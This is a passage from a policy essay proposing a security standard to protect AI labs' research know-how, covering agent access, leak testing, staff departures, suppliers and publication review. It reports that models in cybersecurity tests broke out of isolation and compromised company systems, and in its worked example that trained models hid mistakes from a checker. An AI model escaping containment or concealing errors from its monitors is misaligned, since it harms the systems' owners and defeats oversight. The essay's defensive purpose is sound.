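Most of these rules assume that the reader is a person, but AI agents now do research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, estimated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total was below the human total. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents had completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

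Checking training runs is one of the jobs that OpenAI's agents do best, but an agent doing it has to see a run's logs and probably its settings, which can add up to much of the recipe. In September OpenAI also reported that agents were good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure, and that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main support channels. An agent that helps every team needs to read many teams' systems. The people who used to answer those questions could also have noticed when somebody asked about a project they weren't working on.

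RAND's ISL4 ban on outside coding assistants would leave most of this reading untouched, because OpenAI's agents are OpenAI's own. A clause for AI systems needs rules that apply inside the company:

- Each agent has its own identity in the access system, belongs to one compartment and can read no more than the person who started it.
- Its memory, search index and logs stay in that compartment and expire with the task.
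- The company does not train a model on registered material if people outside the compartment can use that model. RAND's ISL2 measure is similar but looser, since it keeps such models within the same security boundary.
- An agent that has to work across compartments needs the same approval as a person.

Restricting an agent's permissions is not enough if it can break out of its environment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not report that research secrets leaked. Still, a standard should treat a capable agent as a possible insider threat and have testers try to break out of its environment from the inside.

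In August OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of that reduction went to other models. This suited OpenAI's goal of containing one model, but a restriction meant to protect know-how has to follow the information. Otherwise researchers could show the same documents to a less restricted model. The SL5 draft has a similar gap, because AI models run their experiments outside the weight enclaves, in the part of the network where research happens, according to *Security Architecture Overview*, which summarises the draft's design.

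In the leak test, the company plants false but harmless settings in registered documents, and a tester questions the assistants from accounts outside the compartment. If *n* varied questions produce no leak, the true leak rate is probably below 3/*n* (the usual 95 percent bound). Three hundred clean answers therefore show only that the rate is probably under 1 percent, which is too weak a bound for a laboratory that asks its assistants thousands of questions a day. An automated tester could ask 300,000 questions and, if none produced a leak, lower the bound to one in 100,000. The test would miss an assistant that conveys the idea in its own words and leaves out the planted detail. NIST plans separate volumes of its control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, which could eventually supply more detailed controls.

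### Staff who join and leave

At ISL2, people who leave lose their access promptly, return their devices, confirm that they have no company data in personal accounts and get a reminder of their continuing duties. Under the clause, the company also records which registered methods the person knows in full, and security staff review the person's file transfers over the previous two years. A review of only the final weeks would have missed Linwei Ding's main uploads.

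A standard would need to require new staff to certify that they have brought no confidential files from a former employer. It would also need to let interviewers ask what a candidate achieved but not how an unpublished method works. The courts won't set this limit, since the judge in xAI's case against OpenAI treated questions about past work as routine.

An auditor can take the last twenty people to leave and measure the hours between each person's final day and the closing of their last account, but this doesn't measure what they remember. RAND warns that former employees may not recognise which of their knowledge is proprietary, so the company has to tell them in the exit interview. This also shows a dishonest employee which secrets are worth most.

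### Suppliers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the outside firms that may hold insights: cloud providers, chat and code-hosting services, makers of security tools that can read the company's code, and contractors. Data-labelling firms belong on the list too, because their workers read the instructions for grading a model's answers, and those instructions are a large part of some post-training methods.

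The SL5 draft's rules for suppliers would transfer well to know-how. Under *Security Architecture Overview*, a company ranks its suppliers by how critical they are, keeps assessing them and passes its requirements down to their subcontractors. Each register entry would also list the suppliers who can see it. Their contracts would require them to report a breach within three days and forbid them to train models on the company's material. The supplier clause also has to cover people who learn things before any contract exists, because RAND expects well-resourced spies to use invented research collaborations and sham investment talks.

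An auditor can test this clause by picking one supplier and reconstructing everything it received in the last three months. The clause does not cover open-source software, because nobody signs a contract for it. In December 2022 attackers replaced one component of a preview version of PyTorch, a toolkit many AI developers build on, with a malicious package that extracted data from infected machines. ISL3's review of outside components is a better defence against such attacks.

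### Publication review

ISL4's publication review sets no limits on the reviewers, so they could also hold back results that are merely embarrassing. Under the clause proposed here, a reviewer would have two weeks to object, after which the author could publish. A refusal would have to cite an entry in the register and would lapse when that entry expires. The review should also cover job advertisements, released code and marketing material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention marketing material as a place where an insight may already be visible.

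An auditor can count the refusals that cite no entry, but not the papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. An anonymous yearly staff survey would give a rough idea of how many papers go unwritten for this reason.

### Detecting and reporting leaks

The company would monitor transfers, plant marked copies and investigate alerts, mostly with measures from ISL3 and ISL4. If it had good reason to suspect that an outsider held a whole registered method, it would tell a designated authority within ten days. Its notice would give the method's codename and type and how it probably got out, but not the technique itself. The authority could then warn other laboratories that use the same supplier or software, which the victim has little commercial reason to do. If the warning takes three months, a technique with an eight-month lead has already lost more than a third of its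 value.

To check detection, a tester removes a marked document by a realistic route, such as a personal cloud account, and the auditor records how long the security team takes to notice. The reporting duty is easier to evade, because a company that doesn't investigate will rarely have good reason to suspect anything. Auditors therefore need to read closed investigations and ignored alerts as well as the reports.

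### Exemptions

A register could easily become a way to hide dangers, so the standard would need a clause that lets a company keep a method secret but not the fact that the method makes models unsafe. Staff could take such findings to a regulator, a lawyer or an approved outside evaluator without permission, and the company could not use its secrecy agreements against them. RAND's ISL2 includes protected reporting of security concerns, and American trade secret law already protects some disclosures of suspected crimes. The clause would cover more than that law does, because a model can be dangerous even if no one has committed a crime.

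Regulators and evaluators would have to protect what they receive at least as well as the company does. An auditor could compare the company's disciplinary cases with the subjects of its internal safety reports, and ask former employees whether they withheld anything. Findings that reveal the company's methods will be the difficult cases. For example, if a company reports that training on a certain kind of feedback teaches models to deceive, competitors learn that it has tried that kind of feedback.

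### Measuring what nobody can count

An audit of know-how has to rely on substitute measures, because security staff can't count ideas or log their movement as they can with weight files.

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People with full knowledge | The owner lists everyone who could rebuild the method elsewhere within three months, and a reviewer interviews a sample | Two people who each know half and talk to each other |
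| Copies | Software searches for the registered files and close matches | Photographs, private notes, rewritten summaries |
| Time to detect a planted marker | A tester removes a marked document and the auditor times the response | Conversations, memorised ideas, documents that a thief rewords |
| Assistant leak rate | An automated tester asks questions from outside the compartment | Ideas passed on in other words |

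The number of people who know the whole method is probably the most useful measure, because it affects the risk of leaks through both disloyalty and carelessness. It is also easy to manipulate, since an owner can divide the method on paper until nobody appears to know all of it. An interviewer would catch some of this by asking people to explain a part of the method next to their own.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If security staff detect 12 of 20 planted documents within a week, the observed rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 percent. A company would need several hundred trials to tell whether a new monitoring tool had raised detection from 60 to 70 percent. The figures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, because each company decides what counts as a method.

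### What auditors look at now

Current work on outside scrutiny of AI developers mostly concerns their models. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's way of letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator who tests a model's answers learns little about who can read the company's research notes.

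Plans for broader oversight haven't clearly reached know-how either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would create a common scale of hazards and place independent examiners inside AI companies, much as federal examiners oversee large banks. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not theft of research. An examiner who works in the building could still check a register more easily than a visiting evaluator. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House has its own framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it by September, so the public can't tell whether it covers a developer's security.

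*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), may offer the better opportunity for a know-how standard. AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, though it does not seek to make them compulsory. It also observes that risks now appear earlier, during development, which is when developers produce most of their know-how.

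Ordinary security certificates come closest to what this standard would need. A company certified under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, keeps an inventory of its information assets. But the company chooses what the certificate covers, and often centres it on the products it sells. If the certificate also covered the company's research network, this inventory could serve as the one the know-how standard would require.

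Auditors are also a leak risk, especially if one firm works for several competing laboratories. They can do most of the checks above using codenames, logs and test results, and read full descriptions only for a random sample, on the company's premises. ISL4 already calls for an independent assessment of each compartment. Using different assessors for different compartments would prevent any one assessor from learning the whole research programme.

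### One post-training method, from entry to lapse

For example, a team might find a way to bring a model to the same score in mathematical reasoning with 30 percent less computing. A small checker model finds the step where the main model went wrong and picks the next practice problem accordingly. By the formula above, the method is worth about four months, so its owner registers it as HARBOUR on 1 March, and the registration lapses in early July.

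HARBOUR consists of 3,000 lines of code, a nine-page design note and 40,000 solutions that outside experts have marked step by step. Twelve people know the whole method, and the owner limits that number to fifteen. The marked solutions have their own entry. At 5 kilobytes each, they total 200 megabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. The central idea fits into one sentence, so the company can realistically protect only the code, the settings and the data.

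The company searches for copies of the design note and finds nine, where the owner expected two. It deletes seven. It then asks its general assistant 3,000 questions from accounts outside the compartment, and two answers contain a planted setting. Both answers come from an automatic meeting summary that the assistant had added to its search index. The company removes the summary and moves the monitoring of HARBOUR's training runs from an agent that serves every team to one that serves only this team.

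The 300 experts who marked the solutions work for a labelling firm. They know that the company pays for marks on every step, but not that a checker model uses those marks to choose problems. The firm's contract covers the instructions, and the owner lists the firm as holding part of the method.

In April the team asks to present the work at a conference. The reviewer refuses until July, citing HARBOUR. Later in April, safety tests show that models trained this way hide some of their mistakes from the checker. The team reports this to an outside evaluator under the exemption and publishes a short warning. The warning doesn't explain how the checker picks problems, but competitors can now guess that the company uses a checker.

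One of the twelve resigns in May to join a rival. Two years of logs contain no unusual transfers, and she returns her laptop and signs the exit form. She still remembers the idea, so the owner records it as exposed, but records the code and data as safe. Her new employer would have to write its own code and pay for its own marked solutions, which might take a couple of months.

After a university group publishes a similar method in June, the owner closes the HARBOUR entry, the company opens the code to all its researchers, and the team submits its paper. The 40,000 marked solutions stay on the register because the university group did not publish its data.
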